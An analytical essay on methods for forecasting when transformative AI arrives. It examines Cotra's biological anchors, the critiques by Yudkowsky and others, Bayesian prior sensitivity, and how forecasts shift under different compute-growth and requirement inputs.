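In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody should settle on a narrow range of years for the arrival of transformative AI, because experts who know the evidence well still disagree so much. Many of these experts also have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, known for expecting transformative AI early, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

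Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years from now. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. The last column in the next table, calculated from these figures, is the average yearly chance if TAI has not arrived before the period begins.

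| Years from 2026 | Ord's probability for the period | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 to 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 6 to 12 | 30% | 6% |
| 13 to 100 | 40% | 2% |

Ord's one in five lies between the 14% and 26% that the two growth rates give, and the yearly chance he assigns eventually falls, as it does when growth in compute slows. Spreading probability evenly over OOMs gives a similar shape over dates, because developers cross many OOMs in the first few years and fewer in each year after that. Several of the experts Ord considers have used compute-based models themselves, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

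Ord's method also has a weakness, because expert opinion has changed a lot in a short time. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. A forecaster who averaged the experts' views at the start of that period would have had a very outdated forecast by the end. But such large swings are also a reason to doubt that today's narrower forecasts are final.

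He is more interested in what people should do with a broad distribution. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because it probably won't come until TAI is almost here. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready.

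But Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on an early date. Training students, founding a research field or writing a book can take years to make a difference. He reckons a new book needs about five years to have a real effect, so on his forecast it has roughly a four in five chance of being in time.

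## Do these models report evidence, or only their priors?

Some critics say that compute-based forecasters get out only what they put in. Bayes' rule makes this charge precise. If x and y are two possible compute requirements, then after a piece of evidence

p'(x)/p'(y) = p(x)/p(y) × L(x)/L(y),

where p, p' and L are again the prior, the posterior and the probability of the evidence. If L is the same everywhere in the range, the posterior equals the prior and the forecaster has learned nothing about R.

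The absence of TAI so far barely changes the relative odds of different compute requirements across most of the range. In Epoch AI's version of the update, L is 95% for a requirement of 10^30 FLOP and almost 100% for 10^40, so the odds between them change by only 5%. The choice of range matters far more. Suppose two forecasters spread their probability evenly across orders of magnitude (OOMs), starting at 10^23 FLOP, and both then rule out everything below 10^27. If one range ends at 10^35 and the other at 10^43, the first forecaster gives the three OOMs above 10^27 a probability of 38% and the second gives them 19%, even though both have the same evidence.

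Cotra's anchors are meant to supply the missing evidence. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* argued that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than repeated measurements. If so, the weights she gave them by judgement are a prior, and the data do little to favour one anchor over another.

Critics who say these models report only their priors can mean that compute is the wrong variable, that the centre of the distribution is arbitrary, or that its width is arbitrary. A good reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

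### Is compute the wrong variable?

Yudkowsky (2021) makes the most sweeping case, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imaginary versions of past forecasters and of Open Philanthropy. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

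In Bayesian terms, an estimate of the brain's computation is evidence about R only if different values of R would lead us to expect different estimates. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates are practically unrelated to R.

He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the hardware available, on what researchers know about building minds, and on how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the hardware. He compares forecasting from that graph to forecasting from a joke law under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing the IQ needed today, and combining several baseless estimates of that IQ would not help.

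In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answers that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if power had the same record as compute and no better measure were available. AI performance would need to improve systematically with the power used for computing, and AI would need to have become insect-like at around insect-level power and started succeeding at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

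This is the best reply to the 20-watt analogy, because these observations are more likely if the brain's computation is related to AI's compute requirements than if it isn't. But the observations are loose. "Insect-like" is not a measurement, and a rough match for insects could easily be off by several orders of magnitude for people.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, the researcher Carl Shulman argued, without relying on biology, that forecasters should give compute the most attention, because the compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few. Paul Christiano added evidence from chess. Modern algorithms would have cut the cost of the compute needed to win the 1995 computer chess championship about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut it by far more than 1,000-fold. But better algorithms mattered much more for matching the programs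 of 2015, because the old ones could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware. The chess evidence therefore supports Shulman when existing methods can reach the goal and Yudkowsky when they can't.

Events since 2021 mostly suggest that compute is a useful variable for forecasting human-level AI. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to human size would level off not far above GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. This gives much less support to the idea that the brain's computation indicates how much compute human-level AI needs.

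### Is the centre arbitrary?

A critic can accept that compute matters and still reject Cotra's central estimate. Yudkowsky argues that 10^43 FLOP, an earlier estimate of the total compute evolution used, was predictably too high as a guide to AI because people were bound to find methods that needed less compute than blind search. He expects any estimate based on training a brain-sized network with today's methods to be too high as well.

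Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents object that if the biological estimate is predictably too high, it is an upper bound and therefore informative. He concedes that there is "some justice to that", then separates his two claims. He argues that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates, and he thinks for other reasons that Cotra's dates are too late.

Karnofsky bases his defence on the upper bound. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build TAI the way Cotra's calculation assumes, and that the calculation leaves out factors that are sure to matter. He uses the calculation to decide which probabilities are hard to defend.

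| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

For 2060, he reasons that developers will be able to afford almost any training run they might need and will have had 40 years to solve other problems. He would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived, which he would normally translate as a 60% to 65% chance that it had. He lowers this to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so dramatic carry a burden of proof, so the reduction is clearly a prior.

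The anchors still constrain forecasts somewhat, since anyone who gives less than 25% has to explain why so much compute and time would not be enough. The upper limit for 2036 has held up less well, because some forecasters now have medians in the early 2030s, which puts their probability for 2036 above 50%.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's report gives people like Yudkowsky, who had separate grounds for expecting AI early, no reason to change their minds. He saw it mainly as a tool for people who started from the view that TAI is nowhere close and can be ignored. In the comments, he wrote that people who had not yet considered the anchors should update on them. One commenter responded that the report seems to need a lot of assumptions to reach a fairly weak conclusion. This commenter had already updated because of GPT-3 and found no new evidence in the report.

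A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a forecaster's prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten OOMs, and the anchors together count as one measurement with an error of five OOMs. The centre of the forecast should then move 80% of the way to the anchors. If the prior's standard deviation is two OOMs instead, the centre should move only 14% of the way.

The calculation assumes that the anchors measure R, which Yudkowsky denies. Two participants in another online discussion disagreed about how to allow for the possibility that they don't. One held that even a wild, error-prone argument with some connection to reality can justify a large update for someone who starts with only vague opinions. The other replied that there are crazy arguments for every possible date, so finding one for a particular date is hardly evidence for it. If the forecaster with the wide prior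 gives the anchors only a 10% chance of being connected to R, the average estimate should move 8% of the way instead of 80%.

The defender gave the anchors a "medium" probability of being a generally good framework, which would justify a substantial update. Someone with no opinion should probably update somewhat, because the alternative is often an intuition with even less support. But the size of the update depends mainly on how likely they think the framework is to be good, which Cotra's calculations can't establish.

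### Did the modeller choose the answer first?

A more suspicious version of the charge is that modellers start with a prior over dates and adjust their inputs until the model reproduces it. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, which fits the rule, and he asks which adjustable inputs made this possible.

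The match is less exact than it looks. Karnofsky did not think a trend line through past forecasts would fit the law closely. He also noted that his own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. This spread is a fair defence against the claim that the report automatically produces an estimate of 30 years, but it also shows how much each person's answer depended on things other than the report.

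In 2026, a commentator suggested that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The reply was that she had little evidence to choose from. In an explanation quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she said she relied mainly on one study, in which the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. The unadjusted figure implies that efficiency grows by 68% a year, still far below the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI later reported. Her adjustment made the error worse, but most of the error came from the data she had. That counts somewhat against the commentator's suggestion, although nobody can know what she would have done with different data.

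### Is the width arbitrary?

Wide distributions look modest, so they can seem the right choice for anyone unsure of a narrower forecast. Yudkowsky gives this view to a character called Humbali, who tells him that since he might be wrong, he should spread out his probabilities and so accept a later median.

Humbali appeals to entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. But greater entropy doesn't determine where the median goes. Suppose someone in 2022 spreads their probability for the arrival of AI evenly over the next 20 years, which puts the median at 2032. The table shows two ways this person could become less certain.

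| Distribution over arrival dates | Entropy (bits) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 2022 to 2042 | 4.3 | 2032 |
| Even from 2022 to 2082 | 5.9 | 2052 |
| Half from 2022 to 2032, half from 2032 to 2132 | 6.0 | 2032 |

The last distribution is slightly more uncertain than the one above it but has the same median. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It has very high entropy, but it implies about 99% confidence that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

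One commenter explained that Humbali's mistake is a natural one, because the median does move later if probability spreads out in both directions but can't spread into the past. But that is only one of many ways to become less certain. Other commenters pointed out that entropy also depends on how the forecaster divides up time, for example into years or into periods of increasing length. A demand for humility therefore can't determine how wide the distribution should be or where its centre should lie.

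A critic writing on the forum LessWrong in 2026 objected to how such models combine guesses. Multiplying guesses works well when each one is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of a little under five. But if one guess is off by a factor of a million, the product will be off by about as much, however good the other four are. The critic thought Cotra's averaging over the anchors also failed, because averaging helps only if the process that generates the alternatives is sound. More than 90% of the evolution anchor's computation takes place in nematodes, which the critic took as a sign that the process no longer reflected reality.

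Astral Codex Ten had argued that such oddities hardly matter, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and using only the middle one barely changes the forecast. The critic countered that if an economist's growth forecast gave some probability to the return of Christ and some to a gift of alien technology, few governments would trust the rest of it just because those two cancelled out.

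The point about multiplication is decisive against single guesses but less so against distributions. An error of six OOMs in one factor matters little if the forecaster gave that factor a standard deviation of five. The question is then whether the stated widths are large enough, and Cotra chose hers, roughly ±5 OOMs around each anchor, by judgement. Widening the distributions does less to answer the objection to the anchors themselves, because it does not make the anchors any more relevant.

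### The missing check against the past

In a discussion attached to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one participant denied that Cotra's model is Bayesian. A Bayesian model needs a prior, which should favour simple hypotheses, and a likelihood, which measures how well each hypothesis fits what has happened. On this view, Cotra's model has no explicit likelihood because it isn't designed to reproduce the history of AI. The other participant thought the model did fit the past reasonably well, and that forecasters commonly call such models Bayesian.

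The objection is overstated. Cotra's removal of small requirements is a crude likelihood, and Karnofsky's observations about insects and vision could be part of another. But Cotra never tested the anchors against a list of earlier achievements. The participants suggested applying the framework to human-level vision or hearing, to see whether it would have greatly overestimated the compute those abilities took. If so, it probably overestimates R as well. The objector had not run this test and admitted not having studied the report closely.

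Yudkowsky proposes two tests. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two or three years, then developers using 2017 methods from before the transformer, the design behind modern language models, should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Developers using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He finds both implausible. If efficiency instead tripled every year, the multipliers would be 9 for two years of progress and about 59,000 for ten, which are easier to believe. These estimates still assume that the old methods could have used the extra compute. In 2006, researchers could barely train networks with many layers, so more hardware might not have helped.

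His imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date of around 2050. A stable date is better than one that recedes every year, but a model can give the same wrong date every year. This model's date also moved once people corrected the rate of algorithmic progress.

Cotra's biological comparison assumes that human designs fall short of natural ones by roughly the same amount across different kinds of artefact, an assumption supported by one eight-page document. The participant who defended rough arguments proposed a better test, in which researchers would define the measurements more strictly, compare more artefacts, and repeat the exercise for 1950 and 2000. If the gaps closed at very different rates, there would be little reason to expect any particular gap for brains. The participant thought this test would take a lot of work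 from people who had more important things to do.

Yudkowsky also points to the record of earlier forecasters. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a brain does about 10^13 operations per second. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Christiano, however, thought Moravec had meant some time between 2010 and 2030, and Kokotajlo noted a passage where Moravec predicted "human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028. Karnofsky considered even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive for 1988, compared with the usual view that AI was nowhere close. If strong AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's record will support biological forecasting more than undermine it, though one good forecast could be luck.

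### What would the method have predicted in 2010?

A method that always makes AI look close is no use, so it matters what Kokotajlo's question about 12 more OOMs of compute would have produced if people had asked it earlier. In an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, he argued that it would not have led to early dates if asked before 2010.

Kokotajlo's first reason is that nobody had scaling trends to extrapolate. He thinks that if someone had described Amp(GPT-7) to leading researchers in 2010, they would have doubted that it could even write grammatical English, and might not have seen why its size mattered. So they would have had no grounds for giving 12 more OOMs an 80% chance of being enough.

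His second reason is that compute was growing slowly. He expected compute to cross five or six OOMs in the 2020s, but a forecaster in 2010, even with that 80%, would have expected it to cross one or two in a decade. If the 80% is spread evenly, this gives a 7% to 13% chance of TAI per decade at the old pace and 33% to 40% at the new one. He adds that the 2020s are special because AI models are approaching the size of the human brain.

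He concedes that the method might have started to suggest early dates by 2015, since a very perceptive observer could have noticed that models were getting bigger and that bigger models worked better. He also admits that Neuromorph and Skunkworks do badly on this test, because people could have made much the same case for them in earlier decades.

This is a good defence of Kokotajlo's forecast, but it works by making the forecast depend on observed trends. An even spread doesn't depend on them, so a forecaster could have used one in 2010. Large training runs grew about ten-billion-fold between then and 2022, so the 2010 frontier was roughly 10^14 FLOP. An even spread from 10^14 to 10^43 FLOP gives each OOM a 3.4% probability. A forecaster who had foreseen the growth in compute would have given human-level AI a 34% chance by 2022, even without counting better algorithms.

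Human-level AI didn't arrive by 2022, but that is weak evidence against the method. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5 to 1 in favour of a sceptic who gave it no chance of arriving by then.

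## What happens to the forecasts when the inputs are changed?

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a model's forecast moves when its inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their central values. A fuller version gives every uncertain input a distribution, samples them all together in a Monte Carlo simulation, and measures how much the spread in the results shrinks when the modeller fixes one input.

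Varying all the inputs together is a better test than varying one at a time when the inputs interact, as they do here. For example, a tenfold lower compute requirement brings the forecast date forward by two years if the supply of compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, but by only one year if it grows by a full order of magnitude. Most published tests nonetheless change one input at a time or replace a few as a group.

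### Cotra's own settings

Cotra published conservative and aggressive settings alongside her best guess, and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. In her best guess, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. According to Epoch AI's summary, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. In the same summary, the chance that TAI is affordable is 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and it reaches 90% only after 2100.

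The conservative setting starts spending at $300 million. This matters little by itself, because spending that doubles every two years makes up the difference in about three and a half years, but slower growth matters more. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that under her conservative assumptions, developers don't get very close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100. Karnofsky had presented the conclusion that the high-end estimates would probably become affordable this century as fairly robust. The comment attributes that conclusion mainly to the assumption that prices would fall faster than they had in the previous decade.

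### A ceiling on hardware progress

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tested the same assumption by limiting how much hardware could ever improve. He argued that the results of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on whether Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper, denser chips, would continue. The last column of the table is a check on his results. It uses the bell-curve version of Cotra's mixture and assumes that 10^33 FLOP is affordable in 2100 without better hardware. That level was chosen to match the first row.

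| Total hardware improvement | OOMs | TAI by 2100, Cotra's model | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% | 34% |
| 144 × 6, or 864-fold | 2.9 | 52% | 57% |
| 144 × 60,000, or 8.6 million-fold | 6.9 | 78% | 78% |

The first two rows show the probability rising from 34% with no hardware improvement to 52% with an 864-fold improvement. Dan Luu, a software engineer who was reviewing the record of futurists, thought a sixfold improvement had caused this rise. A model that sensitive would be hard to take seriously. Christiano, who disclosed that he is married to Cotra, explained the mistake in an online discussion. Luu then corrected his post and called the error fairly major, but he did not think it affected his conclusion because it was one example among many.

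Christiano's main point was that the forecast probability changes roughly in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) added. About three OOMs add 18 percentage points and four more add 26, or a little over six points per OOM. He would expect this from a report that spreads its probability of transformative AI over about 20 OOMs.

The proportionality also shows that each extra order of magnitude of supply adds the probability the forecaster had already put on that order of magnitude. The test mostly measures the prior, so the bell-curve version comes close to nostalgebraist's figures without any information about hardware.

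It also makes the 34% less strange than nostalgebraist found it. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP in 2100 will be about $2 trillion. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, roughly the 2020 price, that buys 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and better algorithms could make this equivalent to a few more orders of magnitude. The result doesn't come from a fault in the calculation, though it is reasonable to doubt that anyone would spend so much on one run.

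Christiano accepted that the difference between 34% and 78% is significant, though he did not think a rise from 55% to 78% by 2100 would matter much. He denied that the test shows hardware drives the whole forecast, because seven OOMs is a large disagreement about one input, and it has much less effect on the forecast for the next ten or 20 years. This seems right, since seven OOMs of extra spending, if that had been possible, would have had the same effect as seven OOMs of cheaper chips.

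### Forecasts from a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute replaced several supply inputs at once. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier contests. About 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's model and leaves her requirement distribution unchanged.

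| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 update) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for compute prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

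The questions don't match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the superforecasters predicted retail prices for chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Their figure for algorithms covers only image recognition up to 2030, but the analysis applies it to the whole century.

| Inputs | TAI affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
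| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Spending growth affects the forecasts most, followed by the fall in compute prices. With the superforecasters' median figures, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. In Cotra's model, spending would have reached its cap of around $500 billion by then, which is more than three orders of magnitude higher. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but not by enough to offset their other answers.

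Some of those answers soon proved wrong. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2024. By 2023, the actual number of FLOP per dollar was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looked too high at that stage, but training costs have since risen about 3.5-fold a year, doubling every seven months, far faster than either forecast. The 2090 median is therefore a poor forecast, though it does show how much the supply matters.

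The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output either. With their median inputs, it gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but their median answer when asked directly was 3.75%. Changing the supply inputs can't explain a gap that large, so they must have disagreed with something the exercise held fixed, such as Cotra's requirement distribution or the assumption that TAI arrives once someone can afford to train it. Part of the gap may also come from their definition of TAI, which required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, as they gave AGI a 13% chance by the same date.

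Their direct answers also have a problem. They gave growth of that kind a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, and an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date.

### Removing the unusual anchors

Astral Codex Ten claims that the middle anchor alone gives nearly the same forecast. This is true for the middle of the bell-curve version but not for its ends. In the last column, the medium-horizon anchor gets all of the 90% that Cotra divided among six anchors.

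| Amount of compute | Chance it is enough, all six anchors | Medium-horizon anchor only |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 14% | 6% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 50% | 51% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 79% | 87% |

Removing the other five anchors leaves the median almost unchanged but more than halves the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough for human-level AI. The model's estimate of the risk of an early arrival therefore depends on the less plausible anchors.

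The cancellation shows only that the median is robust to one particular deletion. As the critic with the economist analogy argued, it doesn't show that the middle anchor is right. If the medium-horizon estimate were five orders of magnitude too low, a forecast built around it would be wrong with or without the other anchors.

### Correcting the growth rate

Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's late dates mainly to an underestimate of growth in effective compute. She and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they ignored the trend towards longer training runs. About three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, came from assuming only 30% annual algorithmic progress.

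According to the same review, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030 when John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model. In his own 2025 write-up, Crox describes changing the growth inputs and also lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Both requirements assume 2022 algorithms.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
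| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement makes more difference than the faster growth. Crox based the requirement on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, so Crox could work out how much more full automation would need. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence, and tried values from 1% to 10%.

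The 2030 figure is his average over several scenarios. The central one, in which growth slows somewhat, reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. An aggressive scenario gives 2026, and a conservative one gives 2035.

In Crox's results, the two changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years when made separately, but by only 11 or 12 years when made together, because each OOM removed from the requirement saves less time when compute is growing faster.

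The diagnosis in Astral Codex Ten fits Cotra's model better. Suppose the largest run starts at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and the requirement follows the bell-curve version of her mixture. Effective compute then reaches the median requirement in 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold every year, and in 2041 if it grows 3.6-fold. Her own median was 2052 because she expected growth to slow as spending approached its cap. Correcting the growth rate can therefore bring her forecast close to 2030 without changing the anchors, as long as the growth lasts.

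However, agreement with current forecasts does not show that the model is right. The correction has improved its estimates of compute supply, but its estimate of the compute needed for TAI remains untested because nobody has built TAI.

### Should the growth rates have been uncertain?

Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude but used fixed paths for prices, spending and algorithms. Hobbhahn argues in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that this makes the model overconfident. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection.

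In his own version, Hobbhahn shortened the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency to between 1.3 and 1.6 years. He also assumed that a transformative model needs about a third as much computation per second as the brain, rather than ten times as much, and cut the genome anchor's weight to 1%.

| Version | 10% chance by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |
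| Hobbhahn's changes to the model | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn's overall view in 2022 | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |

The gap between the first and last dates shrinks from 53 years to 27 because, when growth is faster, the same uncertainty about the compute requirement covers fewer years. Hobbhahn did not claim to know that much more than Cotra, so he widened his overall forecast by hand, partly to make up for the missing uncertainty about growth.

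The commenter expected a proper treatment to make the forecast both wider and later, partly because they thought hardware prices would halve only every three or four years. A reader replied that extra uncertainty should also make early dates more likely. The bell-curve version supports the reader. With growth fixed at 3.6-fold a year from 2020, the chance that TAI is affordable by 2030 is 10%. To add uncertainty, a forecaster could give a one-in-four chance to 10.7-fold growth and the same chance to 1.2-fold growth, which are equally far from 3.6 in OOMs.

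| Annual growth | Weight | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25% | 1% |
| 3.6-fold | 50% | 10% |
| 10.7-fold | 25% | 40% |
| Average | | 15% |

The average rises by half even though the uncertainty is symmetrical, because fast growth can add 30 points and slow growth can remove only nine. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and suggests that a formal analysis with distributions for the growth rates might have shown that those rates were crucial. That seems likely, provided the distributions had been wide enough to include what happened. A narrow distribution around 30% annual progress would have barely reduced the error.

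Hardware prices also show how easily such a distribution could have been centred on the wrong value. Hobbhahn, too, had expected them to fall more slowly than Cotra did, but he withdrew the argument in 2023 because it ignored the faster, lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use.

### Tests of the Direct Approach

Convergence Analysis tested Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which normally gives a median forecast of 2033, by changing the two inputs that Epoch AI set by polling its staff. One is how many times slower people are than an ideal judge at detecting a model's writing, and the other is how much text the model has to produce undetected. The middle column is calculated from the central values, using the scaling law and the 5/7 adjustment that turns Epoch AI's upper bound into an estimate.

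| Change | Approximate rise in the requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| People 5 to 100 times slower than the ideal judge, instead of 7 to 433 | 1.8 OOMs | 2039 |
| Ten times as much text | 4.6 OOMs | 2057 |
| People only 2 to 5 times slower | 5.7 OOMs | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis didn't consider any of these values wildly implausible, yet they move the median by up to 43 years. The delay per order of magnitude grows from about three years in the first row to more than seven in the last, because growth in compute slows over time in the model.

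Changes in the other direction had much less effect, and the earliest median they produced was 2025. The model rules out most requirements that developers have already reached, so the median could not move much earlier.

The corrected Chinchilla constants, which lower the notebook version's median requirement by about two OOMs, also change its dates.

| Output | Original constants | Corrected constants |
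|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| By 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| By 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |

The chance by 2030 nearly doubles, while the chance by 2100 rises by only six percentage points. By 2100, the compute supply exceeds most of the possible requirements under either set of constants.

### One model with several priors

These tests use different models, so it is hard to compare the effect of the prior with the effect of growth. A simpler calculation can change both:

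1. Give a 10% prior probability to the case in which no amount of compute is enough, and spread the other 90% over requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms.
2. Remove requirements below 10^30 FLOP, roughly the level of the largest runs in 2026 if efficiency has tripled every year, and renormalise.
3. Let the supply grow from 10^30 FLOP by either one OOM or half an OOM a year, up to a ceiling of 10^42 FLOP.

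Both log-uniform priors cover 20 OOMs, and both lognormal priors have a standard deviation of 5.5 OOMs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for fast growth and the second is for slow growth.

| Prior | Chance within ten years | Years to the median | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10^23 to 10^43 | 66% / 33% | 8 / 15 | 79% |
| Lognormal, centred on 10^33 | 74% / 43% | 6 / 12 | 80% |
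| Log-uniform, 10^28 to 10^48 | 49% / 25% | 10 / 20 | 59% |
| Lognormal, centred on 10^38 | 55% / 21% | 9 / 19 | 67% |

With these wide priors, the ten-year chance depends most on the growth rate. Halving that rate lowers the chance by 31 to 34 points in the lognormal cases and exactly halves it in the log-uniform ones. Moving the prior up by five OOMs, a factor of 100,000, lowers the chance by 8 to 22 points. The choice between a lognormal and a log-uniform prior matters even less.

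Halving the growth rate doubles the wait until the median forecast date. Raising the prior by five orders of magnitude adds about three years to that wait if growth is fast, and five to seven if it is slow.

The growth rate has no effect on the chance by 2100, because even the slow supply reaches its ceiling by about 2050. The chance by then depends on the prior and the height of the ceiling. If the supply stopped at 10^36 FLOP instead of 10^42, the chance by 2100 would fall from 79% to 39% with the first prior and from 67% to 27% with the last. Nostalgebraist's test changed this kind of ceiling, so it had a large effect on the figure for 2100 but would have had much less effect on the figures for the next decade.

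A narrower prior changes the ranking. If the standard deviation is three OOMs, as in Barnett's distribution, and growth is slow, a bell curve centred on 10^33 FLOP gives a 62% chance of TAI within ten years, while one centred on 10^38 gives 14%. Two forecasters with narrow priors can therefore agree about the supply of compute but disagree about whether TAI is likely in the next decade.
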